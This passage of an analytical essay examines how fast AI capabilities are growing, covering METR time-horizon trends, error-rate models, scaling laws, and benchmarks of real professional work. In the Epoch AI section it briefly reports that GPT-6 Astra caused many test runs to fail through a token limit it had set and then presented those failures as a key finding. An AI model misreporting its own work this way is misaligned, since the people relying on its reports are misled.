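The hyperbola is harder to dismiss, since growth seems to have sped up after METR's comparison ended. METR's lead author has written that there is a good argument for expecting faster-than-exponential growth eventually. A system that could do every task people can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. He also warns that there is little data on how quickly growth would accelerate.

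Several estimates point to a shorter doubling time since 2024. Kwa and colleagues noticed that o3 was significantly above the long-run trend. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025 up to August. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January 2026 update, gives growth of about tenfold a year (doubling about every 3.6 months), compared with threefold before 2024.

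Critics have good reason to doubt the exact size of this speedup. From o3 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew from 110 minutes to 12 hours in about ten months, doubling every 3.7 months. But the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6's horizon allows a doubling time anywhere from 1.9 to 6.5 months, and 6.5 months is hardly faster than the old trend. This range overstates the uncertainty somewhat, because unusually easy tasks would raise both models' horizons. Even so, an error in one model's score affects a trend measured over ten months much more than one measured over seven years.

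Errors that affect only long tasks are more worrying, since only recent models can do those tasks. Most of the longer tasks have no human timings, a point METR's lead author credits to a colleague, Tom Cunningham. If researchers consistently overestimated how long these tasks take, part of the acceleration in 2025 would come from their estimates. METR's noise adjustment gives some idea of the effect, because it made little difference to models before Claude Opus 4.5. With the adjusted figure of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6, the doubling time since o3 would be 4.9 months. That is still shorter than seven months, but by much less than without the adjustment. The bias could also go the other way. If METR gave the hardest tasks to the most skilled people, as ErnestScribbler suspects it may have, those tasks look shorter than they should and recent progress has been faster than it seems.

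METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Models moved through this range between GPT-4 and o3, so some of the apparent speedup around 2024 probably came from the tasks rather than from faster improvement in the models. Above 30 minutes, however, the relationship is close to METR's assumption, so this doesn't explain the rapid growth since o3.

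The speedup was probably real, and Epoch AI's comparison of curves also supports this. But it may not last. The post that gave the tenfold figure also predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

### Work that is less like a test

METR's tasks mostly involve software, and horizons in other fields can be very different. METR applied the method to several other fields and found exponential growth there too, but from different starting points. According to its lead author, horizons in math were fairly similar to those in software. In visual computer use, where a model operates programs by looking at the screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were bad at seeing what was on it. He put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

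A factor of 40 to 100 is between five and seven doublings. If visual computer use improves as fast as software did in the original study, it is three to four years behind software. If its doubling time is 3.6 months, the lag is about two years or less. The lag matters to Amodei's forecast because his "most things" covers many kinds of work, and the software trend alone isn't enough to predict a date for the slower ones.

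Even within software, the measured rate of progress depends on the tasks. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from public software projects, they found a doubling time of around 70 days. On their own tasks, the doubling time for models from the same period was 143 days. They suspected that the benchmark's time estimates were too low for the easier problems, which would make older models look worse and progress look faster.

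The tasks are also cleaner than most jobs. They come with complete instructions and a definite way to succeed, and they don't require knowing a company's history or talking to a colleague. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the worker is busy. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, with no plateau on the messier tasks. This result is probably the best reply to the charge that METR measures only tidy work, but even the messier half of these tasks were scored by a program.

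How long a task takes also depends heavily on how well the person knows the project. Kwa and colleagues tested models on problems from METR's own code and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The models' success rates matched predictions based on the contractors' times but fell short of those based on the maintainers' times. If the same ratio applied to a 12-hour horizon, a maintainer would need between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours for the same work. These shorter figures are more relevant to an employer considering whether a model can replace an experienced employee.

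Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is much bigger and is widening. He compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google released on how their models perform on real work inside the companies. For 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gave an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes.

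The 12 minutes matters more than the ratio, because the ratio relies on a figure of 26.7 hours that METR never measured. Naam got that figure by converting ECI scores into time horizons. Opus 4.6 had an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes in February, and seven months of growth at the fast recent rate would bring that to about four and a half hours, which is still more than 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Some gap was to be expected because the tasks are different, but a gap this large means that METR's hours can't be read as hours of an employee's ordinary work.

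### The harder tasks of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports results from METR's expanded and harder task suite. The suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, along with more open-ended work.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Task length grew from 12 hours in February to a 40-hour week by September, which is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months, consistent with that rate. So the slowdown some people expected in 2026 had not appeared by November, at least on tasks that a program can check.

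Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes one task in which models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers. METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are improving on such tasks too. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while a year earlier the best models were "clearly below the bar". But these ratings aren't measured in a unit such as hours, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

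Longer tasks also raise a problem with measuring difficulty in hours. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one small fault, because each step depends on the last. Cotra argues that longer projects are easier to divide, since a month of programming is often a collection of smaller jobs that a team could do in parallel, and a year's work nearly always is. METR already declines to count a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task. If most month-long projects can also be split into smaller jobs, a model that reliably does 80-hour tasks might be able to manage projects of any size by dividing the work among copies of itself. Its measured horizon would then rise sharply without much change in its underlying ability.

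Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. Cunningham has proposed rating long tasks by how many days a large team would need, which would better reflect the part that can't be split. But METR would have to re-rate the old tasks in this new unit before anyone could tell whether the trend line was still straight.

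## Why the same progress can look exponential, steady or flat

The length of software tasks that AI can finish has doubled every few months, while Epoch AI's index has risen by a roughly constant 14 points a year since late 2024. Scores on individual benchmarks rise quickly and then flatten near 100 percent. A single regular improvement can produce all three patterns, depending on the unit used to measure it.

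### From loss to errors

Reducible loss, the part that more training can remove, falls as a power of training compute. Compute has itself grown by a roughly constant factor g each year, so after t years it has gone from C₀ to C₀·g^t. Putting this into the scaling law gives

A·(C₀·g^t)^(−α) = A·C₀^(−α) × g^(−αt)

On the right-hand side, only the last factor changes with time, and it shrinks by the same proportion every year. The power law in compute becomes an exponential decline over time only because compute grows exponentially.

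Fogelson and colleagues connect this decline to mistakes. If we ignore the part of text that nobody could predict, a model with reducible loss L gets the next token right with a probability of about e^(−L). If an answer has T tokens and all of them must be right, the chance of a correct answer is e^(−LT). When LT is small, the error rate is about LT, so halving the reducible loss halves the error rate. With Chinchilla's exponents, that takes about 90 times the compute.

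This model of answering a question is crude, since it treats tokens as independent and allows only one correct wording. But the different curve shapes depend only on the error rate falling by a constant factor each period.

### From errors to task lengths

Suppose that a task has n steps, that a model fails each step with probability ε, and that a single failure ruins the task. If failures are independent, the chance of finishing is (1 − ε)^n. Setting this to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time:

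n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69/ε

Halving the error rate per step doubles the length, from about 69 steps at 1 percent to about 138 at 0.5 percent.

In the table, the error rate halves from each row to the next. If each halving takes the same time, the rows are equally spaced in time.

| Error rate per step (ε) | Accuracy on one step | log₁₀(1/ε) | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Task length at 50 percent success |
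|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 92% | 1.1 | 0.02% | 8 steps |
| 4% | 96% | 1.4 | 2% | 17 steps |
| 2% | 98% | 1.7 | 13% | 34 steps |
| 1% | 99% | 2.0 | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 2.3 | 61% | 138 steps |
| 0.25% | 99.75% | 2.6 | 78% | 277 steps |
| 0.125% | 99.875% | 2.9 | 88% | 554 steps |

Accuracy on one step levels off, while task length grows exponentially. The logarithm of 1/ε rises steadily, by 0.3 in every row. Engineers call this logarithm the number of nines (99 percent is two nines, 99.9 percent is three).

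The chance of finishing 100 steps stays near zero, then climbs quickly, then more slowly, much as scores on ARC-AGI-3 did. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that a steady fall in errors is why benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

The choice of unit can change the date when a forecaster predicts AI will overtake people, though not the date when it does. Suppose a model's error rate fell from 2 percent to 1 percent over the past year, and a skilled person's is 0.25 percent. A straight line through the accuracy figures reaches the person's level in nine months. A straight line through the logarithms of the error rates takes two years, and one through the task lengths takes six. The two-year forecast is right if the error rate keeps halving every year, but the two measurements behind all three forecasts can't show that it will. The long record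 of time horizons is valuable because it gives some evidence of which unit produces a straight line.

### Do errors behave this way?

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used the independent-steps formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't. They then tested models on a long but very simple task. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words, and a list of words whose numbers it had to add up. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

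With a required success rate of 80 percent, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one response and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. By the formula, that is about one error in 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude, or accuracies per step of 99.99 and 99.95 percent. A test of single steps would hardly show this difference.

However, the error rate was not always constant. Models became less accurate over many turns when they gave running totals without reasoning first. Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns and found that models then made more new mistakes. Larger models were just as susceptible, but Qwen3 models that had learned to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

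Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied a similar idea to METR's data. In his model, an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need for the task. Its chance of success then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50 percent time horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time on one-day tasks would succeed a quarter of the time on two-day tasks.

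The model predicts that the 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord plotted his curve for six AI models and judged, without a formal statistical comparison, that it fitted roughly as well as METR's. His curve has one adjustable number for each AI model, and METR's has two. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would imply, perhaps because they are better at correcting their mistakes or because the data mixed people of different ability.

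The constant failure rate looks less convincing for newer models. Claude Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon was only a tenth of its 50 percent horizon. By then Ord had changed his mind. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a more flexible formula called a Weibull curve:

chance of success = e^(−(λt)^k)

Here t is the task's length in human time and λ sets the overall failure rate. The risk of failure per minute is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

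Zhao showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that such data can't establish that the risk falls during a task. Some tasks are harder per minute than others. The agent fails the hard ones early, so its successes at long tasks come mostly from easy ones, and the average risk appears to fall even if the risk is constant within every task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

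Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. The model Qwen3-8B had to work through chains of simple arithmetic. It got every step of a 24-step task right in 697 of 800 attempts, but in only 573 when the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step task. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on longer chains. So the independent-steps model is not exactly right, at least for these two fairly small language models.

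These corrections matter a great deal at 99 percent reliability, where the Weibull curve gives a horizon one twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and the data can't show which is right. The corrections matter less to the growth of the 50 percent horizon. In the Weibull formula, that horizon is proportional to 1/λ for any fixed k. Ord reported that λ had fallen as models improved while k had hardly changed. If λ halves at regular intervals, the horizon doubles at the same intervals, whether or not the risk is constant within a task.

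### Bounded and unbounded measures

The choice of unit also affects whether the gap between the best models and cheaper ones appears to widen. Fogelson and colleagues compare a developer that spends exponentially more on training every year with one that has a fixed budget. The second developer benefits only from better chips and methods, so its effective compute also grows exponentially, but more slowly.

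They prove that on any measure with a maximum, the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to nothing, provided that more compute never lowers the score. Both approach the same ceiling, and the richer one gets there first. For a measure with no maximum that grows reasonably smoothly, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Going from 10²⁵ to 10⁵⁰ operations raises this double logarithm, in base 10, only from 1.4 to 1.7. Task length and the number of nines grow much faster than that in this model, so the gap never closes on those measures.

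Skill at a game can have both kinds of measure. Suppose a program's strength is its ratio of wins to losses against a fixed opponent, with no draws. At a ratio of 10 to 1, it wins 91 percent of its games. A tenfold increase in strength raises the win rate to 99 percent, and another raises it to 99.9 percent. Each tenfold increase adds 400 points to the program's Elo rating, the measure chess players use. The same improvement is exponential in strength, steady in Elo and nearly flat in win rate. The win rate is the relevant measure for someone who only wants to beat the world chess champion, and a chess program on a cheap smartphone can now do that.

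Fogelson and colleagues give a similar example of two programmers who use the same models but have different needs. One checks an AI agent's code every few hours and needs it to be correct. As the error rate approaches zero, this programmer has less reason to pay for a better model. The other wants to give the agent the longest possible task, and so keeps benefiting as models improve.

### Compute alone is too slow

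Task lengths derived from the scaling laws grow exponentially, but too slowly to match METR's measurements. If doubling the time horizon takes 90 times the compute, and training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the horizon should double about every three years. METR's original trend had a doubling time of about seven months, and its recent trend is closer to four.

Better algorithms and data can't plausibly fill a gap of this size. If each doubling of the horizon takes 90 times as much effective compute, doubling it every seven months would require effective compute to grow more than 2,000-fold a year. Algorithms and data would have to contribute a factor of about 500 to that growth, but most estimates of their contribution are around threefold a year.

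The likelier explanation is that task length depends on compute more strongly than this simple model implies. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated the relationship using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains models of different sizes trained with nearly the same methods. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, the time horizon followed a power law with an exponent of 0.454. Doubling the time horizon therefore took about 4.6 times the compute, far less than 90 times.

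With that exponent, training compute growing 4.5-fold a year would by itself double the horizon about once a year. To match METR's long-run trend, algorithms would have to improve about 3.5-fold a year, including gains from training after the text-prediction stage. Whitfill and colleagues derived this figure from the trend, so it isn't independent evidence for the trend. The figure is close to estimates made in other ways, which is encouraging, but its 95 percent interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

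The exponent is also uncertain, because it comes from two model families and most of the horizons are estimates inferred from benchmark scores. The line levels off somewhat at the top, though this may be partly because the larger Llama models had too little training text for their size.

In these results, the 90-fold increase in compute that halves the reducible loss would make the horizon nearly eight times as long. One possible reason for such a strong response is that models catch some of their own mistakes, which the independent-steps formula doesn't account for. Suppose a step fails only if the model makes a mistake and then misses it when checking. If both rates halve, the failure rate falls to a quarter and the horizon quadruples. With a second check whose miss rate also halves, the horizon would become eight times as long. This is only an illustration, and average loss over web text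 may instead be a poor guide to errors on software tasks.

Growth in compute and better algorithms do not fully explain the faster recent pace. If each doubling takes 4.6 times as much effective compute, doubling every four months means effective compute grows about 97-fold a year. Growth in compute and Whitfill and colleagues' figure for algorithms together account for about 16-fold. To the extent that the speedup is real, reinforcement learning, tools and better data would have to account for the remaining factor of six a year.

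Reinforcement learning can plausibly supply much of this. In Sinha and colleagues' addition task, DeepSeek-V3 could handle at most about six steps in one response when it answered directly. R1, the version of it trained to reason, managed more than 100, a gain of at least four doublings. Tools such as code execution also help, because error messages alert the model to mistakes. But developers can introduce reasoning only once, so they would need other improvements of similar size to sustain the faster rate.

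### Exponential in what?

In June 2026, Amodei wrote that AI's scaling laws "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". Taken literally, this is wrong. If capability were exponential in compute, adding a fixed amount of compute would always multiply capability by the same factor. If every extra 10²⁵ operations doubled capability, for example, a model trained with 5×10²⁶ operations, about as many as Grok 4, would be more than 500 trillion times as capable as one trained with 10²⁵.

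The published laws predict much smaller gains. With Whitfill and colleagues' exponent, the same 50-fold increase in compute would make the tasks a model can complete about six times as long.

Amodei knows the scaling laws well and probably meant that capabilities grow exponentially over time as computing power increases. That claim is defensible, but it needs two things that the scaling laws don't provide.

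First, compute has to keep growing exponentially. If developers instead added the same amount of compute to their training runs every year, without improving their methods, the time horizon would double between year 1 and roughly year 4.6, and wouldn't double again until year 21. Whitfill and colleagues argue that slower growth in compute would also slow progress in algorithms, because researchers need compute for experiments. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, or cuts it by about 45 percent if growth in research staff is also counted. Using OpenAI's projections of its spending, they estimated that AI would reach a one-month horizon in 2033, four years later than if the trend in compute continued. They assume that AI can't speed up research much without more compute, which Amodei would likely dispute.

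Second, the claim depends on how capability is measured. The laws he refers to predict loss, which falls toward a floor. With the log-linear gains from reinforcement learning that he described to Patel in February, even exponential growth in training would make scores rise only linearly over time. This fits his June statement only if "capabilities" means something other than the score, such as task length.

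Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used a different unit in *Three Observations* (2025), where he wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By this definition, intelligence grows steadily when resources grow exponentially. Epoch AI's index shows something close to this steady growth, and Fogelson and colleagues note that the index correlates strongly with the logarithm of compute.

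Altman instead wrote that the economic and social value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. The two executives may agree about the facts, since Altman's measure of intelligence could be the logarithm of Amodei's.

But Altman's claim about value is much less certain than his claim about intelligence, and he offered no data for it. Even if value grew exponentially, investment might not pay off. If value rose in proportion to task length, for example, ten times the training compute would yield about 2.8 times the value. For the investment to pay off, value would have to rise faster than that, or the cost of compute would have to fall quickly enough to make up the difference.

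Altman compared AI with Moore's law on price. He wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, while Moore's law meant a doubling every 18 months. This avoids most of the difficulty because it holds ability fixed and measures the change in dollars.

### Does intelligence have a natural unit?

IQ scores don't provide one, because they only show where a person ranks among other people, on a scale whose average is set at 100.

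Fogelson and colleagues think a unit is appropriate if equal gains in it matter equally to the people concerned. Sinha and colleagues suggest task length for a similar reason: employers pay people for their time, so an AI that can do longer tasks may be worth proportionally more. Choosing a unit for its usefulness seems better than choosing whichever one gives the neatest line on a graph.

However, usefulness depends on the purpose. Raising a translation's accuracy from 99.9 to 99.99 percent is worth almost nothing for a menu and a great deal for a drug's instructions. Usefulness also changes as AI improves. People once earned a living doing arithmetic, and the market price of that work collapsed when machines could do it. The wage paid for a task before AI can do it is therefore a poor guide to the task's value afterward.

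The stronger objection is that no single scale exists. Ord pointed out that AI fails at some tasks people do very quickly, such as simple spatial reasoning, and easily does others that would take people an extremely long time, such as rote mathematics. The time a task takes people therefore can't be a consistent measure of how hard it is for AI. Any overall measure has to combine abilities that improve at different rates, and the method of combining them can determine the result.

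Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks in two fields, and the length of the tasks it can do doubles every six months in the first field and every two years in the second. After four years, the lengths are 256 hours and 4 hours. Their ordinary average has grown 130-fold, their geometric mean 32-fold, and the lower of the two lengths fourfold. Each is a reasonable summary for some purpose, but the lower length is probably the most relevant for a job that requires both skills.

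Amodei's forecast that AI will surpass most humans at most things is easier to defend here than his comparison with Moore's law, because testing it doesn't require a unit of intelligence. One only has to list the things, compare AI with people at each, and count how often it wins.

The count would still be a bad way to predict the date. Like the chance of finishing 100 steps, it could stay low for years and then rise very quickly, as many abilities passed the human level at about the same time. A forecaster would do better to track a measure that improves regularly well before that point, such as task length, separately for each kind of work.

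## AI in real use: work quality, revenue and the speed of AI research

If AI is close to surpassing most humans at most things, people who give it real work should increasingly be able to use the results without redoing them. Researchers test this directly by comparing AI's output with a professional's. Indirect evidence includes how fast programmers work with AI, how much customers pay for it, and whether AI companies have begun to improve their models faster.

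### Epoch AI tries to automate its own jobs

Epoch AI has twice tested whether models could do its staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee. Each got one attempt and no human help.

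Epoch AI graded the results against a checklist of what it expects from employees, with 100 percent meaning that it could hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent, and that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of the work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low token limit for the models it was testing that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models, a mistake that can be worse than no result because somebody has to notice it.

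In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that, once again, none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although they score about the same on Epoch AI's index. Two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

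A model that meets 82 percent of checklist items on average can still complete very few tasks in full. Suppose a task has 20 items, and the model meets each one independently with a probability of 0.82. Its chance of meeting all 20 is 0.82^20, or about 2 percent. It would need a probability of about 97 percent on each item to have an even chance of meeting them all. As with long chains of steps, the share of finished tasks can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly.

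Epoch AI has already removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. "No task" is therefore a slightly unfair summary, because if testers drop the tasks that AI can do, only the ones it fails will be left.

### Two tests against professionals

OpenAI's GDPval covers much more of the economy. OpenAI chose 44 occupations that people do largely on computers, from the nine industries that contribute most to US output, and had experts write 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. One task is to prepare a price quote for a medical equipment maker's customer. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

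*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026, experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to professionals' work on 60 percent of the tasks and called 14 percent a tie. On this test, AI therefore did at least as well as professionals on about three quarters of the tasks before Amodei gave his speech.

This is probably the best single result in favor of his forecast, but it has limits. The instructions include everything the model needs that it can't find on the web, and it never has to ask a client what they meant. About 5 percent of the tasks ask for predictions about a period that has since passed, so a model can look up what happened. A count of wins also doesn't show how bad the losses are, and an employer may care more about the worst tenth of the work than about the average.

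AI systems have scored much lower on the Remote Labor Index. To build it, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork, such as 3D models, animations and floor plans. A project took the freelancer 29 hours on average and cost the client about $600. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find the AI's version at least as good as the freelancer's.

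When the test came out, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects (6 projects). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent (38 projects) by July 2026, less than a year later.

That growth reflects changes in the testers' setup as well as better models. The original tests had a one-hour time limit and gave the models little of the relevant software. The latest ones allow 24 hours and provide more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticizes each draft. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it costs more to run.

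Scores on other tests of office work vary widely. APEX-Agents uses tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and an AI grades the answers against a list of facts. The best score was 30 percent in February 2026, and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists 75.5 percent, though on a revised version of the test. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks from projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts to search. Claude Fable 5 had the best score on this test too, but The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that it met every criterion on only 3 percent of tasks.

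| Test | Work | How graders decide | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Office tasks of about 7 hours | Experts compare it with a professional's work | 74% as good or better |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects of about 29 hours | People judge it as a client would | 15.8% as good or better |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law tasks of about 2 hours | An AI checks a list of facts | 75.5% |
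| AA-Briefcase | Office projects of several weeks | Checklist | 3% met every criterion |
| Epoch AI's November trial | Epoch AI's own work | People use the checklist for employees | 82% of items on average, no finished task |

Part of the spread comes from the passing standard, since meeting every criterion is much harder than beating one professional. The kind of work also matters, because the Remote Labor Index includes a lot of image, sound and 3D design work, which language models are weak at.

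In the Remote Labor Index, AI models did no worse on projects that had taken freelancers longer, so METR's method of rating tasks by human hours doesn't explain the pattern of results. The models still can't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A forecaster therefore can't use the time horizon for software to predict when AI will be able to do remote work in general.

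All these tests compare AI with people who do the work for a living, or with the standard an employer sets for them. That is the stricter reading of Amodei's sentence in New Delhi, and the 15.8 percent score on the Remote Labor Index falls far short of it. The looser reading compares AI with most people, who would score close to zero on the index. On that reading, the score is compatible with the forecast having largely come true for this kind of work.

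Using the stricter comparison, Mollick (2026) concluded in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" qualifies as AGI, which Mollick defined as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. The definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people. Mollick also points out that it leaves out most jobs, since using a computer is only one part of them.

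### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The proof also covers a more general version of the conjecture.

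Claude, with some human guidance, proved a result that mathematicians had been trying to prove for 167 years. A few days later there was a version of only 76,000 lines, which Michael Rubinstein also checked in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The original was more than 200 times as long as it had to be. That hardly matters for a proof, because a computer can check every line, but a client would send back a business report that was 200 times too long.

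The same company's models can therefore prove the Riemann hypothesis but still fall short of an employee's standard when planning a modest research project. The most likely reason is that there is no reliable way to check a research plan, as there is for a proof.

During reinforcement learning, a checker supplies the reward, so a developer can let the model practice on millions of problems without paying anyone to read the answers. A checker also helps once the finished model is in use, because it can pick out a correct answer from many attempts. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1 percent of its attempts. If it makes 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or over 99 percent. Without a checker, a person would have to look for the correct answer among 500 plausible ones.

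AI is not yet good at judging this sort of work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it so that its overall pass rate on four earlier models matched the human judges'. The AI judge then passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9 percent of the projects, while human judges had passed it on 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A judge can catch this only by opening the 3D file. In Epoch AI's trial, Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

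Games also have a built-in checker, because the program records who won. In *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game, the player builds a deck of cards over a long series of fights. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best models went in six months from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90 percent of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model wins 20 percent of runs, while top human players win about 85 percent. So a reliable checker doesn't guarantee that AI will immediately surpass the best people, but progress toward that level has been very fast.

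### Do the skills carry over?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be verified and its performance on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they don't assume that this would end in superintelligence, and they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability.

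If they are right, a forecast for "most things" would need evidence about open-ended work as well as mathematics and programming, because open-ended work is a large part of what people do.

Amodei had answered a version of this argument in February, when Patel suggested that his emphasis on verification showed he didn't believe the models generalize. Amodei replied that he already saw abilities carrying over to tasks that can't be checked, which made him almost sure AI would be able to do them. He kept a little doubt about work such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery as fundamental as the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. If he was wrong, he said, AI would still do all the checkable tasks and many, but not all, of the others.

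There is good evidence of a wide gap between AI's performance at mathematical proof and at work that people have to judge, but it is less clear that the gap is growing. AI has also improved quickly at the second kind of work. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in under a year, and the best score in Epoch AI's trial rose from 65 to 82 percent in about a month, if the two rounds are comparable. METR's ratings of how well models design tests also rose within a year. An MIT study found slower progress, with AI's success rate at text-based tasks rising by up to 11 percentage points a year by a "minimally sufficient" standard, according to Fortune (2026). None of these measures shares a unit with measures of mathematical proof, so nobody can say whether the gap has grown.

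Amodei claims that practice on checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks. Improvement on open-ended tasks doesn't prove this, because developers can also train on open-ended work directly by paying experts to grade it, and they don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to separate the two effects. The small experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which isolated the effect of math training, had mixed results. The cause may not matter much for the forecast itself, but it matters for the speed of progress, because developers have to pay experts again for each new kind of work, but not for skills that carry over from checkable tasks.

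### Programmers with and without AI

A model can fall short of an employee's standard and still make employees faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomized trial in which METR tested this. METR recruited 16 programmers, who listed 246 tasks they needed to do on software projects they had contributed to for years. It then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task.

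The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. This is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. The tools were from early 2025, and AI is least likely to help experts on familiar projects, because they already know where everything is.

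METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). Programmers from the original trial now finished tasks in 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more, so neither result rules out AI having no effect on speed.

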